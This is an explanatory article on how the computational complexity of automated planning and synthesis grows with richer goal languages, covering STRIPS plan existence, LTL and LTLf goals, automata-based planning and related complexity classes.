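# The computational cost of richer goal languages in planning and synthesis

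## Goals, plans and the measurement of difficulty

In automated planning, a program called a planner takes a description of a world and a goal, and returns a way of acting that achieves the goal. Reactive synthesis, a neighbouring field that grew out of hardware and software design, does a similar job for systems that must keep responding to outside events. Both fields use a goal language, which is the set of expressions in which a user may state a goal, together with their meanings. This language is fixed before any search begins. Goal languages range from narrow ones, which allow only goals of the form "arrive at a state like this", to very wide ones.

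If a searcher accepts a wider range of goals, how much harder does its task become? The answer matters for particular planning programs and for general-purpose search, meaning any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have exact answers for many goal languages.

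### One robot and three goals

Take a delivery robot on one floor of an office building, with rooms A, B and C off a corridor and a call button in each room. Its owner might give it any of these goals:

- Be in room B.
- Visit A before B, and never enter C.
- Answer every call eventually, forever.

A domain describes the robot's world: the possible states, and what each action does in each of them. De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (FOND is short for "fully observable nondeterministic"), define a domain by five parts: a set of true-or-false facts, whose combinations are the states; a set of actions; a starting state; a rule for which actions the robot may take in each state; and a relation that links a state and an action to the possible next states. If that relation always allows exactly one next state, and the robot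 sees the whole state, the world is predictable. Otherwise, part of what happens is determined by something outside the robot's control, called the environment. For example, a door may jam, or a person may press a button. Worst-case analysis treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the robot.

A run of the robot produces a trace, the sequence of states and actions from the start: corridor, enter A, in A, leave, corridor, enter B, in B. In a predictable world, the planner can write the plan as a list of actions before the robot moves. If the environment is unpredictable, a fixed list is usually too rigid, and the robot needs a strategy, a rule that chooses the next action from what it has observed so far.

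A run satisfies a reachability goal, such as "be in room B", if it arrives at a state with the right property. A temporal goal constrains the whole trace. For example, two runs can end in the same state in room B, but only the one that went through A first satisfies "visit A before B". Reachability goals are the special case of temporal goals in which only arrival counts.

These goals differ in the kind of strategy the robot needs. De Giacomo and Rubin point out that if any strategy guarantees a reachability goal, then so does a memoryless one, which looks only at the current state. A robot in the corridor that must visit A before B needs memory, because its next move depends on whether it has already visited A. The goal of answering calls forever is different again, because no finite run completes it. For endless goals in a predictable world, the method in *Automata-Theoretic Approach to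 Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2000) returns a finite sequence of actions followed by a loop, so even an infinite plan has a finite description.

### Short descriptions of large worlds

Suppose the floor has twenty rooms, each with a door that is open or shut and a call light that is on or off. These 40 true-or-false variables have 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, not counting the robot's location. In general, n such variables describe 2^n states.

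A planning language such as PDDL, the standard one in the field, describes each action by its conditions and effects, so nobody has to list the states individually. To enter room 7, for example, the robot must be in the corridor and door 7 must be open; afterwards the robot is in room 7 and no longer in the corridor. A few dozen such rules specify what every action does in each of a trillion states. This is called compact representation, and researchers usually measure difficulty relative to the size of the compact description. De Giacomo and Rubin, for instance, define the size of a domain as its number of variables, which is the logarithm of its number of states.

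The difficulty of a planning problem depends on how the size of its input is measured. De Giacomo and Vardi analyse planning in a predictable world in two ways. When the input is a full list of the states, the problem is easy, needing only a logarithmic amount of memory, provided the machine may guess. When the input is the compact description, the same problem is PSPACE-complete, a label explained below that almost every expert takes to mean there is no fast general method. The planner's task is the same in both cases, but the compact description is exponentially shorter, so the work is exponentially larger relative to the input.

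Nearly all conceivable worlds are too irregular to describe compactly, as De Giacomo and Vardi show with a counting argument. A single action can map W states to next states in W^W ways, but descriptions whose length is proportional to log W can distinguish only some fixed power of W of them. Complexity results for planning are about worlds that have structure, such as digital circuits and office floors.

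### Writing temporal goals as formulas

The standard language for temporal goals is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977 to reason about programs that never stop. An LTL formula describes an infinite trace. The smallest formulas are facts such as b, "the robot is in room B", and operators build longer formulas from shorter ones. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

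| Formula | Read as | Holds at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ | not; and; if … then | the ordinary logical condition holds at that step |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds one step later |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now up to just before that |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds now and at every later step |

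A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Only X and U are necessary, because F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, meaning "φ never fails".

With a, b and c for the robot's presence in the three rooms, "be in room B" becomes F b. "Visit A before B, and never enter C" becomes

(¬b U a) ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c

that is, stay out of B until you are in A, get to B at some point, and keep out of C throughout. For the calls, let r mean that a call comes in and s that the robot answers. The goal is then G (r → F s): at every step, if a call comes in, an answer follows sooner or later. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a year over each call satisfies it. It also lets one answer settle several calls that have piled up. People who write specifications have to watch for gaps like these.

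The order of operators matters too. G F b, "always eventually b", holds if the robot keeps returning to B forever. F G b, "eventually always b", holds only if the robot at some point enters B and stays there forever.

LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but reads formulas over finite traces, which changes the meaning of many of them. The last step has no next step, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. G ¬c means "keep out of C until the run stops", whereas in LTL it means the robot must stay out of C forever, even after the delivery. G F b and F G b become equivalent, since over a finite trace both hold exactly when the robot is in B at the last step. G (r → F s) requires only that no call is unanswered when the robot stops, so a robot that switches itself off before anyone has pressed a button satisfies it. LTLf suits goals such as "be in room B" and "visit A before B", but goals that must hold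 forever need LTL.

Goal languages can differ in expressive power (which sets of traces they can describe) and in succinctness (how briefly they can describe a given set). Büchi automata, for example, are more expressive than LTL but sometimes far less succinct. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but an automaton can also express goals that no LTL formula can, such as "be in B at every even-numbered step" with the odd-numbered steps left free. However, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, the automaton for a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula. A goal language may therefore make planning look hard either because it can describe more sets of traces or because it describes the same sets in fewer symbols.

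### The classes

Complexity theory sorts problems with yes-or-no answers into classes. The basic problem for planning is plan existence, which *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) defines as the question of whether a given planning task has a plan. Each class contains the problems that some algorithm can solve within a given resource limit on every input of size n, including the hardest ones. A polynomial limit is a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^5.

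P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "fast". NP contains those where a yes answer has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a list of 300 names by testing 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

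PSPACE allows an amount of memory polynomial in the input size n, and any amount of time. EXPTIME allows exponential time, 2 raised to a polynomial in n, and EXPSPACE allows that much memory. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, 2 raised to an exponential in n. For n = 10, the exponential 2^n is 1,024 and the double exponential 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, EXPSPACE, 2EXPTIME contains the one before it. Each space class is contained in the time class that follows it because a machine with m bits of memory has roughly 2^m possible configurations and loops forever if it repeats one. A machine that halts must therefore do so within roughly 2^m steps.

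A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to it. A complete problem is thus as difficult as anything in its class, and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the rest. Plan existence in a predictable world is PSPACE-complete. Helmert and Röger conclude that it therefore has no polynomial algorithm unless P = PSPACE.

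### Which gaps are theorems

The "unless" is needed because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. A proof that they are equal would also give P = NP, since NP lies between them, and Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, still counts P versus NP as open. A proof that they differ would require a method for separating classes of ordinary computation. In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), in Computational Complexity, the proof gives no technique for the traditional classes. Ryan Williams showed in 2025 that memory of about √(t log t) suffices to simulate any computation of t steps, but this does not separate P from PSPACE. Reducing the memory below every fixed power of t would, but according to the open-problem entry *Improve TIME[t]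 ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, separations of this sort are far beyond current techniques.

Most experts still believe in the gap. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P ≠ NP, which would imply P ≠ PSPACE. However, in October 2026 OpenAI disproved another respected hardness assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-part clauses, requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. That is still far from polynomial, and as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. But lower bounds that researchers had derived from the hypothesis can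 no longer rely on it.

Some gaps between complexity classes are proven. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s, shows that sufficiently more time always lets machines solve more problems. The proof builds a machine that takes a program as input, runs it on its own text for t steps, and gives the opposite answer. This takes somewhat more than t steps. No program that always finishes within t steps can match this machine on every input, because on its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. It follows that P differs from EXPTIME, and EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME. The same argument for memory separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE, and therefore from 2EXPTIME, which contains EXPSPACE. It is still unknown whether some neighbouring classes differ, such as PSPACE and EXPTIME, or EXPSPACE and 2EXPTIME.

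A 2EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs doubly exponential time, whereas a PSPACE-complete problem is known to need more than polynomial time only if P differs from PSPACE. Polynomial-time translations turn every problem in 2EXPTIME into a 2EXPTIME-complete one, including problems that the time hierarchy theorem shows need doubly exponential time. A much faster algorithm for the complete problem would therefore solve those problems faster than the theorem allows. On some inputs of size n, any algorithm needs at least about 2^(2^(n^ε)) steps for some fixed ε above zero, where ε appears because a translation may lengthen its input. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, deciding whether the robot can reach room B in a predictable world would take only polynomial time, but a 2EXPTIME-complete problem would still need doubly exponential time.

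These are statements about the worst inputs. Fortnow remarks that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. The same caution applies to complexity classes above NP.

### Separating the goal from the world

A planning problem has two inputs, the domain and the goal, and a single complexity label doesn't separate their effects. Domain complexity is how difficulty grows with the size of the domain when the goal is fixed. Goal complexity is how difficulty grows with the size of the goal when the domain is fixed. De Giacomo and Rubin argue for keeping them apart because domains are typically large and goals small. The robot's building may take forty or four hundred variables to describe, while the instruction about rooms A, B and C fits on one line. For LTLf goals against an unpredictable environment, they find the problem EXPTIME-complete in the size of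 the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal. The second exponential comes from the goal, so adding rooms to the building without lengthening the instruction increases the difficulty at most exponentially.

The same care is necessary with the comparison people most often use to show how much harder rich goals make planning, because it changes both the goal language and the world. It sets reaching a state in a predictable world, which is PSPACE-complete, beside synthesis for LTL goals against an environment, which is 2EXPTIME-complete by a 1989 result of Pnueli and Roni Rosner. The difference therefore can't be attributed to temporal goals alone. De Giacomo and Vardi keep the world predictable and allow any goal that a Büchi automaton can express, and planning remains PSPACE-complete. Helmert and Röger list a result showing that if actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent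 sees only part of the state, even reaching a state, with a goal such as "be in room B", is 2EXPTIME-complete.

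## Reaching a state in a predictable world

The narrowest goal language in common use only lets a user list facts that must hold when the plan ends, such as "be in room B, with door 7 shut". Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists for such a goal is PSPACE-complete and showed which restrictions make the problem easier.

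STRIPS is a planning language that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, and it strongly influenced PDDL. In the propositional version that Bylander analyses, a task has four parts:

- a set of conditions, the true-or-false facts that make up a state;
- a set of operators (the actions), each with preconditions that must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions that hold afterwards;
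- an initial state;
- a goal.

Preconditions, postconditions and goals are lists of literals, where a literal is a condition or its negation. An operator changes only the conditions its postconditions mention. The operator for entering room 7 has two preconditions (in the corridor, door 7 open) and two postconditions (in room 7, not in the corridor). "Not in the corridor" is a negative postcondition, also called a deletion.

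The details vary between authors. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026), for example, allows only positive preconditions and goals. This generally doesn't limit what can be expressed, because a separate condition "door 7 is shut" can replace the negation of "door 7 is open", as long as every operator that changes one also changes the other.

### A plan of a million steps

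A short problem description can require a very long plan. Let n conditions stand for the digits of a binary number, all off at the start. Operator i requires digit i to be off and every lower digit to be on. It turns digit i on and every lower digit off, which adds 1 to the number. The goal is for all n digits to be on.

With three digits, the plan passes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven steps. In every state but the last, exactly one operator applies (the one for the lowest digit that is off), so no shorter plan exists. For n digits, the shortest plan has 2^n − 1 steps. With n = 20, a task with twenty conditions and twenty operators needs a plan of 1,048,575 steps.

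No task with n conditions needs a plan of more than 2^n − 1 steps. As Bylander notes, a longer plan must visit some state twice, and removing the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that still works.

The counter's plan is not long because its goal has n literals. If the goal is only "digit 20 is on", the shortest plan still has 524,288 steps.

A counter will eventually reach all ones, so we know immediately that a plan exists, but writing it out takes exponential time. Jonsson and Bäckström (1998), in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*, note that most analyses study existence and tacitly assume that generation is about equally hard, although people who use planners want the plan itself. The distinction matters little for hardness results, because a program that quickly generated a plan, or reported that there was none, would also quickly determine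 whether one exists.

### Proving that a long plan exists in little memory

The memory that PSPACE allows is too little to store an exponentially long plan, but Bylander's algorithm never stores one. It answers questions of the form "can the planner get from state S to state T in at most N steps?" as follows:

1. If N = 1, check whether S and T are the same state, or whether some operator leads from S to T.
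2. If N is larger, try every possible state M as a midpoint. For each M, ask whether the planner can get from S to M in half the steps, and then whether it can get from M to T in the other half.

To decide plan existence, the algorithm asks this question for the initial state and each state that satisfies the goal, with N = 2^n.

Every question leads to questions about half as many steps, so after n halvings only single steps are left. The machine erases its work on the first half before starting the second. At any moment it therefore holds one chain of at most n + 1 unfinished questions, each involving three states of n bits. For the 20-digit counter this comes to about 1,260 bits plus some bookkeeping, whereas the plan would fill about five million bits. The machine can establish that a plan exists while storing only a few of its states at a time.

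The midpoint algorithm can take an enormous amount of time. It tries up to 2^n midpoints at each level, with two reachability checks for each, so the total can reach 2^(n² + n) checks, or about 10^126 for n = 20. An ordinary search that marks each state it reaches would finish the same task in about a million steps, but it would need memory for a million marks. The midpoint algorithm is used to prove a theorem about memory and is impractical for planning.

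The proof in *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) uses a machine that guesses one operator at a time and stores only the current state and the remaining cost budget. By Savitch's theorem, whose proof is the midpoint argument, a machine that doesn't guess can do the same with roughly the square of the memory. Because the original machine tracks a budget, the proof also covers goals with a cost limit, and "reach this state at a cost of at most K" is PSPACE-complete too.

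### Turning a computer into a planning task

The other half of the theorem is that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The proof translates any computation by a Turing machine with limited memory into a planning task. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned on one cell, and a control unit in one of a fixed number of states. A typical rule is "in control state q, reading symbol a, write b, move one cell to the right and switch to control state r".

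Helmert and Röger's translation of a machine that never uses more than m cells has three kinds of condition, "the control state is q", "the head is on cell i" and "cell i contains a". The initial state describes the machine with its input on the tape. Each combination of a rule and a cell gets one operator. Its preconditions are that the machine is in the rule's control state, the head is on that cell, and the cell contains the rule's symbol. Its postconditions delete those three conditions and add the ones for the new control state, the new head position and the symbol written. The goal is the single condition that the machine is in its accepting state.

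A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The resulting planning task is also small. A machine with 10 control states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells becomes a task with 4,010 conditions and at most 30,000 operators, although the machine has about 10^481 possible configurations. A polynomial algorithm for plan existence would have to determine whether such a machine accepts without simulating it step by step.

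In this task, as in the counter, at most one operator applies in any state, so the planner has no choices to make. The hard part is predicting where a long forced sequence of operators ends. Bylander points out that the result holds whether a planner is hierarchical, reactive, case-based or anything else.

### What the goal contributes

The goal in the hardness proof is the same single fact however large the machine is, so the hardness comes entirely from the operators. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete in the size of the domain even for the simplest goals. If the domain is fixed and only the goal varies, the problem becomes easy. A fixed domain has a fixed number of states, so a program can list the reachable ones in a table once and check every new goal against it. The table may be extremely large, but it doesn't grow with the goal.

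Allowing only short goals does not, in general, make planning easier. Bylander replaces any list of goals with a single new condition, the "supergoal", by adding an operator that has the whole list as its preconditions and the supergoal as its postcondition.

The trick fails if operators may have only one precondition, and short goals then do help. When a planner works backwards from the goal, an operator with two preconditions replaces one goal with two subgoals, and these can multiply until they cover the whole state. If each operator has only one precondition, it replaces one goal with one subgoal, so a search that starts with g goals never has to consider more than g literals at a time. With 100 conditions and two goals, there are only 19,800 pairs of literals to consider, compared with 2^100 states. Deciding whether a plan exists with one precondition per operator is therefore polynomial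 for any fixed number of goals, but it is PSPACE-complete if the number is unlimited.

### Which operators make planning easy

Bylander believed that an intractable theory could not explain intelligence, so he looked for restrictions under which planning becomes tractable. He varied how many preconditions and postconditions an operator may have, and whether they may be negative.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Plan existence |
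|---|---|---|
| any | any | PSPACE-complete |
| at most two, all positive | at most two | PSPACE-complete |
| any | one | PSPACE-complete |
| one | any | PSPACE-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of goals |
| any | positive only | NP-complete |
| one | one, positive | NP-complete |
| positive only | positive only | polynomial |
| positive only | one | polynomial |
| none | any | polynomial |

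Bylander shows that two positive preconditions and two postconditions per operator are enough for PSPACE-completeness by splitting each step of the Turing machine into three smaller operators. The first combines the control state, head position and symbol into a single condition, the second rewrites the symbol, and the third moves the head. The operator for entering room 7 also has two positive preconditions and two postconditions, so a language that can describe a robot walking through a door already allows operators of the form for which planning is PSPACE-complete.

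Without deletions, planning drops to NP. Conditions can only change from false to true, so a plan needs at most n steps for n conditions and can be checked quickly by simulation. Finding a plan is still hard, because a bad choice of operator cannot be undone. Bylander shows this by encoding 3-SAT. Each variable x gets two operators, "make x true" and "make x false", and each can be used only if the other has not been. Other operators mark the clauses that the chosen values satisfy, and the goal is to mark every clause.

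If preconditions must be positive as well, applying an operator never blocks another operator or undoes a goal. A planner can apply every operator whose preconditions hold, repeat until nothing changes, and check whether the goals hold. This takes polynomial time, but finding a *shortest* plan is still NP-complete, even when each operator has one positive precondition and one positive postcondition. This is because one intermediate condition may help achieve several goals, and choosing the smallest set of these conditions is hard.

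When preconditions are positive and each operator changes only one condition, deletions are harmless too, because the planner can rearrange any plan so that it first makes conditions true and then makes conditions false. Bylander shows that the blocks world, a classic test problem about stacking blocks, fits this pattern after a slight change of encoding. The planner can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. Planning is also easy when operators have no preconditions, because the planner can work backwards. It chooses as the last step an operator that makes some goal true and makes none false, crosses off the goals that operator achieves, and repeats with the goals that remain.

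### One precondition and one postcondition

Bylander left open the case where each operator has one postcondition, positive or negative, and at most a fixed number of preconditions. In 2014 Anders Jonsson, Peter Jonsson and Tomas Lööw showed that two preconditions already make the problem PSPACE-complete, contrary to Bylander's suspicion that the difficulty would rise gradually with the number allowed. With one precondition the problem is NP-hard, but whether it belongs to NP is unknown.

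Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, approach this through the length of plans. If every solvable task of this kind has a plan of polynomial length, the problem is in NP, since a machine can check such a plan by simulation. (The converse doesn't follow. Even if some plans had to be exponentially long, there might be some other short proof that they exist.) The team used a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to look for the tasks with the longest shortest plans:

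| Conditions | Longest shortest plan found | Limit for any task, 2^n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 steps (proved maximal) | 31 |
| 6 | 39 steps (proved maximal) | 63 |
| 7 | 50 steps (not proved maximal) | 127 |

The six-condition case took about two weeks on one processor core. The numbers grow slowly. Plan length grows only with the square of n in a family of tasks that two members of the team had studied earlier, reaching 165 steps at n = 16. These results fit the conjecture that plan length stays polynomial, but three data points and some hand-made families are weak evidence about the worst case.

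Their general theorem is much weaker than the conjecture. It covers tasks in which, for every condition, some operator turns it on, another turns it off, and the two operators' preconditions don't contradict each other. Wherever both preconditions hold, the planner can flip the condition either way, which creates shortcuts. For n ≥ 16, a shortest plan therefore has at most 3 · 2^(n−2) steps, which is three quarters of the number of states and still exponential. The team also asked the language model DeepSeek v3.2 to complete the proof. It produced an argument for a bound proportional to n³, but one of the team's own four-condition examples contradicts a claim the argument relied on. They leave the question open.

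### Separating the PSPACE-complete cases

The PSPACE-complete label covers so much that it gives little information about any particular planning language. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) complain in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that "almost everything is PSPACE-complete, or worse." Many researchers consider STRIPS too limited to model interesting problems, yet it has the same label as far more powerful languages. Most benchmark problems for planners are NP-complete or easier.

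Bäckström and Jonsson show how coarse the label "PSPACE-complete" is. They prove that plan existence remains PSPACE-complete even if checking whether an action applies, computing its result, or testing whether a state satisfies the goal is itself a PSPACE-complete problem. A single action could therefore consist of solving an entire STRIPS task without changing the complexity class. Likewise, the goal language can include any property of a state that a program can check in polynomial memory.

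Bäckström and Jonsson trace the problem to plan length, which outweighs every other source of difficulty. They therefore ask for a plan of at most L steps and write L as a string of L ones. For the 20-digit counter, the bound then takes up 1,048,575 symbols instead of 20 binary digits, and an algorithm that steps through the whole plan takes time roughly proportional to the length of its input. Complexity theorists usually avoid such padding because it makes problems look easier than they are, but Bäckström and Jonsson use it deliberately to remove the effect of plan length and see what difficulty remains.

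The padded problem is NP-complete for STRIPS and for any other language in which a program can check each step in polynomial time. If checking a step is NP-complete, as it typically is when actions have timing constraints, the padded problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". PDDL allows any number of alternations in its preconditions, so it contains fragments at every level. As with P and NP, nobody has proved that the levels differ.

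Their lower bound on the number of bits a machine must guess to solve the padded problem assumed the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) have since refuted that hypothesis, so the bound has lost its support. The NP-completeness result and the hierarchy never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't speed up any real search. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

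Padding can also reveal differences in complexity between goal languages. Suppose a robot can turn on any of n switches, one per action, and must reach a setting that makes a given formula true for all values of its other variables. No plan needs more than n steps, but checking the goal requires showing that no values of the other variables make the formula false. With goals like this, the padded problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level higher than when goals are lists of facts. Without padding, the problem is PSPACE-complete for both goal languages.

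## Temporal goals in a predictable world

Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete when the world is predictable, its description is compact, and the goal can be any LTL or LTLf formula. Bylander's hardness result for STRIPS carries over because ordinary goals are also temporal goals. For example, "be in room B" can be written as F b. De Giacomo and Vardi show that temporal goals make the problem no harder by reducing them to reachability in a larger graph.

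### The robot's errand as an automaton

To "visit A before B, and never enter C", the robot has to keep track of its progress. An automaton with three states can do this by reading the robot's location at every step. The table gives the next state for each location.

| Automaton state | Corridor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing done yet | 1 | 2 | stuck | stuck |
| 2: has been in A | 2 | 2 | 3 | stuck |
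| 3: has been in A, then B (accepting) | 3 | 3 | 3 | stuck |

"Stuck" means that there is no next state, so the run fails.

Pairing each of the three automaton states with each of the four locations on the map gives twelve pairs, of which the robot can reach six without getting stuck. It starts at (corridor, 1). Entering A leads to (A, 2), going back out leads to (corridor, 2), and entering B leads to (B, 3), which is accepting. The paired graph has no edge from (corridor, 1) into B, even though the door to B is open. The corridor appears in the graph three times, once with each automaton state, so an ordinary graph search can find the plan without separately tracking where the robot has been.

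If the goal is in LTLf, the robot can stop at (B, 3). In LTL the trace never ends, and the run has to pass through the accepting state infinitely often. The robot can do this by leaving and re-entering B forever.

### Reaching an accepting pair twice

For a world with W states and a goal automaton with S states, the product graph has S × W pairs. An action leads from one pair to another if it takes the first pair's world state to the second's and the automaton has a matching move. In De Giacomo and Vardi's version, the automaton reads a location as the robot leaves it, which delays acceptance by one step. A plan for an endless goal exists exactly when some accepting pair can be reached from the start and then reached again from itself. De Giacomo and Vardi print this test as three lines of Prolog, beside a three-line program for ordinary planning. Apart from the names, the programs differ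 only in the extra condition that the accepting state must lead back to itself.

This is also why the plan is a finite sequence followed by a loop. An accepting run visits accepting pairs infinitely often, and there are finitely many pairs, so some accepting pair repeats. The planner keeps the actions up to the first visit to that pair, then loops through the actions between the first and second visits. Since every action has one outcome, the loop returns the world to the same state each time. For the robot, the sequence is "enter A, leave, enter B" and the loop is "leave, enter B". In a larger world, the sequence and the loop can each have as many steps as the product has pairs.

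### Why polynomial memory is enough

A program that writes out the whole product can run the test in time proportional to the product's size, but that size can grow exponentially with both the compact domain and the goal formula.

The automaton grows because programs usually build it by splitting each temporal operator into a condition on the present and a condition on the next step. For example, φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Each automaton state is then a set of formulas that must hold from the next step on, and m formulas have 2^m subsets. Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Propositional Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, give a simple example that needs 2^n states, the goal of making each of n facts true at some point, in any order. For a robot that must visit twenty rooms, the automaton has 2^20 = 1,048,576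 states, one for each set of rooms the robot may already have visited.

(Infinite traces need one more thing, since a run could put off the ψ in φ U ψ forever. The usual remedy gives each "until" its own set of accepting states and adds a counter that cycles through these sets. With k of them, the number of automaton states grows by a factor of k.)

The PSPACE algorithm searches the product without writing it out. It guesses an accepting pair, then guesses a path from the start to that pair and another from the pair back to itself, one step at a time. It stores only the accepting pair, the current pair, the next pair and a little bookkeeping. In a world with 40 variables, a pair for the twenty-room goal takes 60 bits, while the product has up to 2^60 pairs, more than a billion billion. The algorithm can check each step directly from the action rules and the formula, so it builds the graph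 "on the fly", generating only the pairs it needs. Savitch's theorem then removes the guessing, as it does for reachability goals.

### Guessing the right branch

The robot's three-state automaton is deterministic, but the translation often produces nondeterministic ones. For example, the automaton for F G b, "eventually be in B and stay there", has a waiting state, which accepts any location, and a final state, which accepts only B. Whenever the robot is in B, the automaton may either stay in the waiting state or move to the final state. Moving leads to acceptance only if the robot never leaves B again, which can't be determined from the trace so far.

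A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs succeeds. The planner therefore needs a sequence of actions and a run of the automaton that accepts the resulting trace, and in a predictable world it can choose both. Its plan determines the whole future, so it can guess that the robot will stay in B from some moment on and choose actions that make the guess correct. De Giacomo and Rubin call this ability of nondeterministic automata "clairvoyance" and point out that planning in a deterministic domain doesn't require a deterministic automaton. If something else could move the robot out of B, the guess might turn out wrong after the planner had made it, and the automaton would have to be determinized.

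The algorithm above stays in PSPACE because it avoids determinization. For an LTLf goal, the nondeterministic automaton is exponential in the size of the formula, and the deterministic one is doubly exponential (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022, *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*). Naming one state of the deterministic automaton can take exponentially many bits, so an algorithm that tracked those states would no longer fit in polynomial memory.

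### What a longer goal costs

Planning has the same complexity class for reachability goals and temporal goals, but its difficulty grows differently with the goal. A fixed goal has a fixed automaton, so the product is larger than the world by only a constant factor. For the errand with A, B and C, that factor is three, however large the building. But if the domain is fixed and the goal varies, planning becomes easy for reachability goals and remains PSPACE-hard for temporal goals.

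A temporal formula can encode a whole planning task. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* translates any STRIPS task into an LTLf formula. The formula requires that an action's preconditions hold just before the action happens, that its effects follow, and that everything else stays the same. It also fixes the initial state, allows only one action at a time, and requires the goal to hold eventually. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the task has a plan.

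A robot could be given such a formula in a world that consists of two switches, which it can set however it likes at every step. This world has only four states, but the robot can use one switch to spell out each state of the STRIPS task, one fact after another, and the other to mark where each new state begins. The formula needs some extra X operators to refer to facts encoded this way, but it stays polynomial in size. Deciding whether the robot can satisfy it is therefore as hard as STRIPS planning in general.

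In the same work, De Giacomo and Vardi show that a goal language can be more expressive without having higher worst-case complexity. They define LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf. Regular expressions describe patterns in a sequence, including repetition, so LDLf can express goals that LTLf can't, such as "be in B at every even-numbered step". Testing whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both languages.

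Star-free expressions describe sets of traces using only "or", "followed by" and "not". They can describe exactly the same sets as LTLf, but as an expression gets longer, the time needed to decide whether at least one trace fits it grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)). Planning for such goals is just as hard, even for a robot with only a few switches to set.

Negation causes the difficulty because a trace fails to match a nondeterministic automaton only if *every* run on it fails. The standard way to negate an automaton is therefore to determinize it first and then swap accepting and rejecting states. This can make the automaton exponentially larger, and when negations are nested with "followed by" between them, each can add another exponential. LTL formulas avoid this because their negations can always be moved inwards until they apply to single facts. For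 instance, "not eventually b" is the same as "always not b". A badly chosen goal language can therefore make determinization necessary again, even in a world with no opponent.

### Compiling temporal goals for ordinary planners

Most fast planners accept only goals about the final state. To use them for temporal goals, Baier and McIlraith translate the goal automaton into extra facts in the domain. Each automaton state gets one new fact, which is true whenever some run on the trace so far ends in that state. Several of these facts can be true at once, because the translation follows all runs in parallel. The new goal is to end with the fact for an accepting state true, which is an ordinary reachability goal.

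One way to update the new facts is to have each action's effects change them directly. The effects then have to specify, in terms of the state before the action, whether a condition such as "every object is in room 4" will be true afterwards, and these specifications can grow exponentially with the length of the condition. Alternatively, the planner can work out the new facts from the current state after each action, with an encoding that grows only in proportion to the condition's length. Both methods still need a new fact for every automaton state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the goal.

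Splitting the goal into parts often makes the translation smaller. For a goal of visiting twenty rooms, the translation can use twenty automata with two states each and require all of them to accept, which takes 40 new facts, instead of using one automaton with 1,048,576 states. Baier and McIlraith also rewrite formulas to move "and" and "or" to the outside so that more goals can be split, but the worst case is still exponential.

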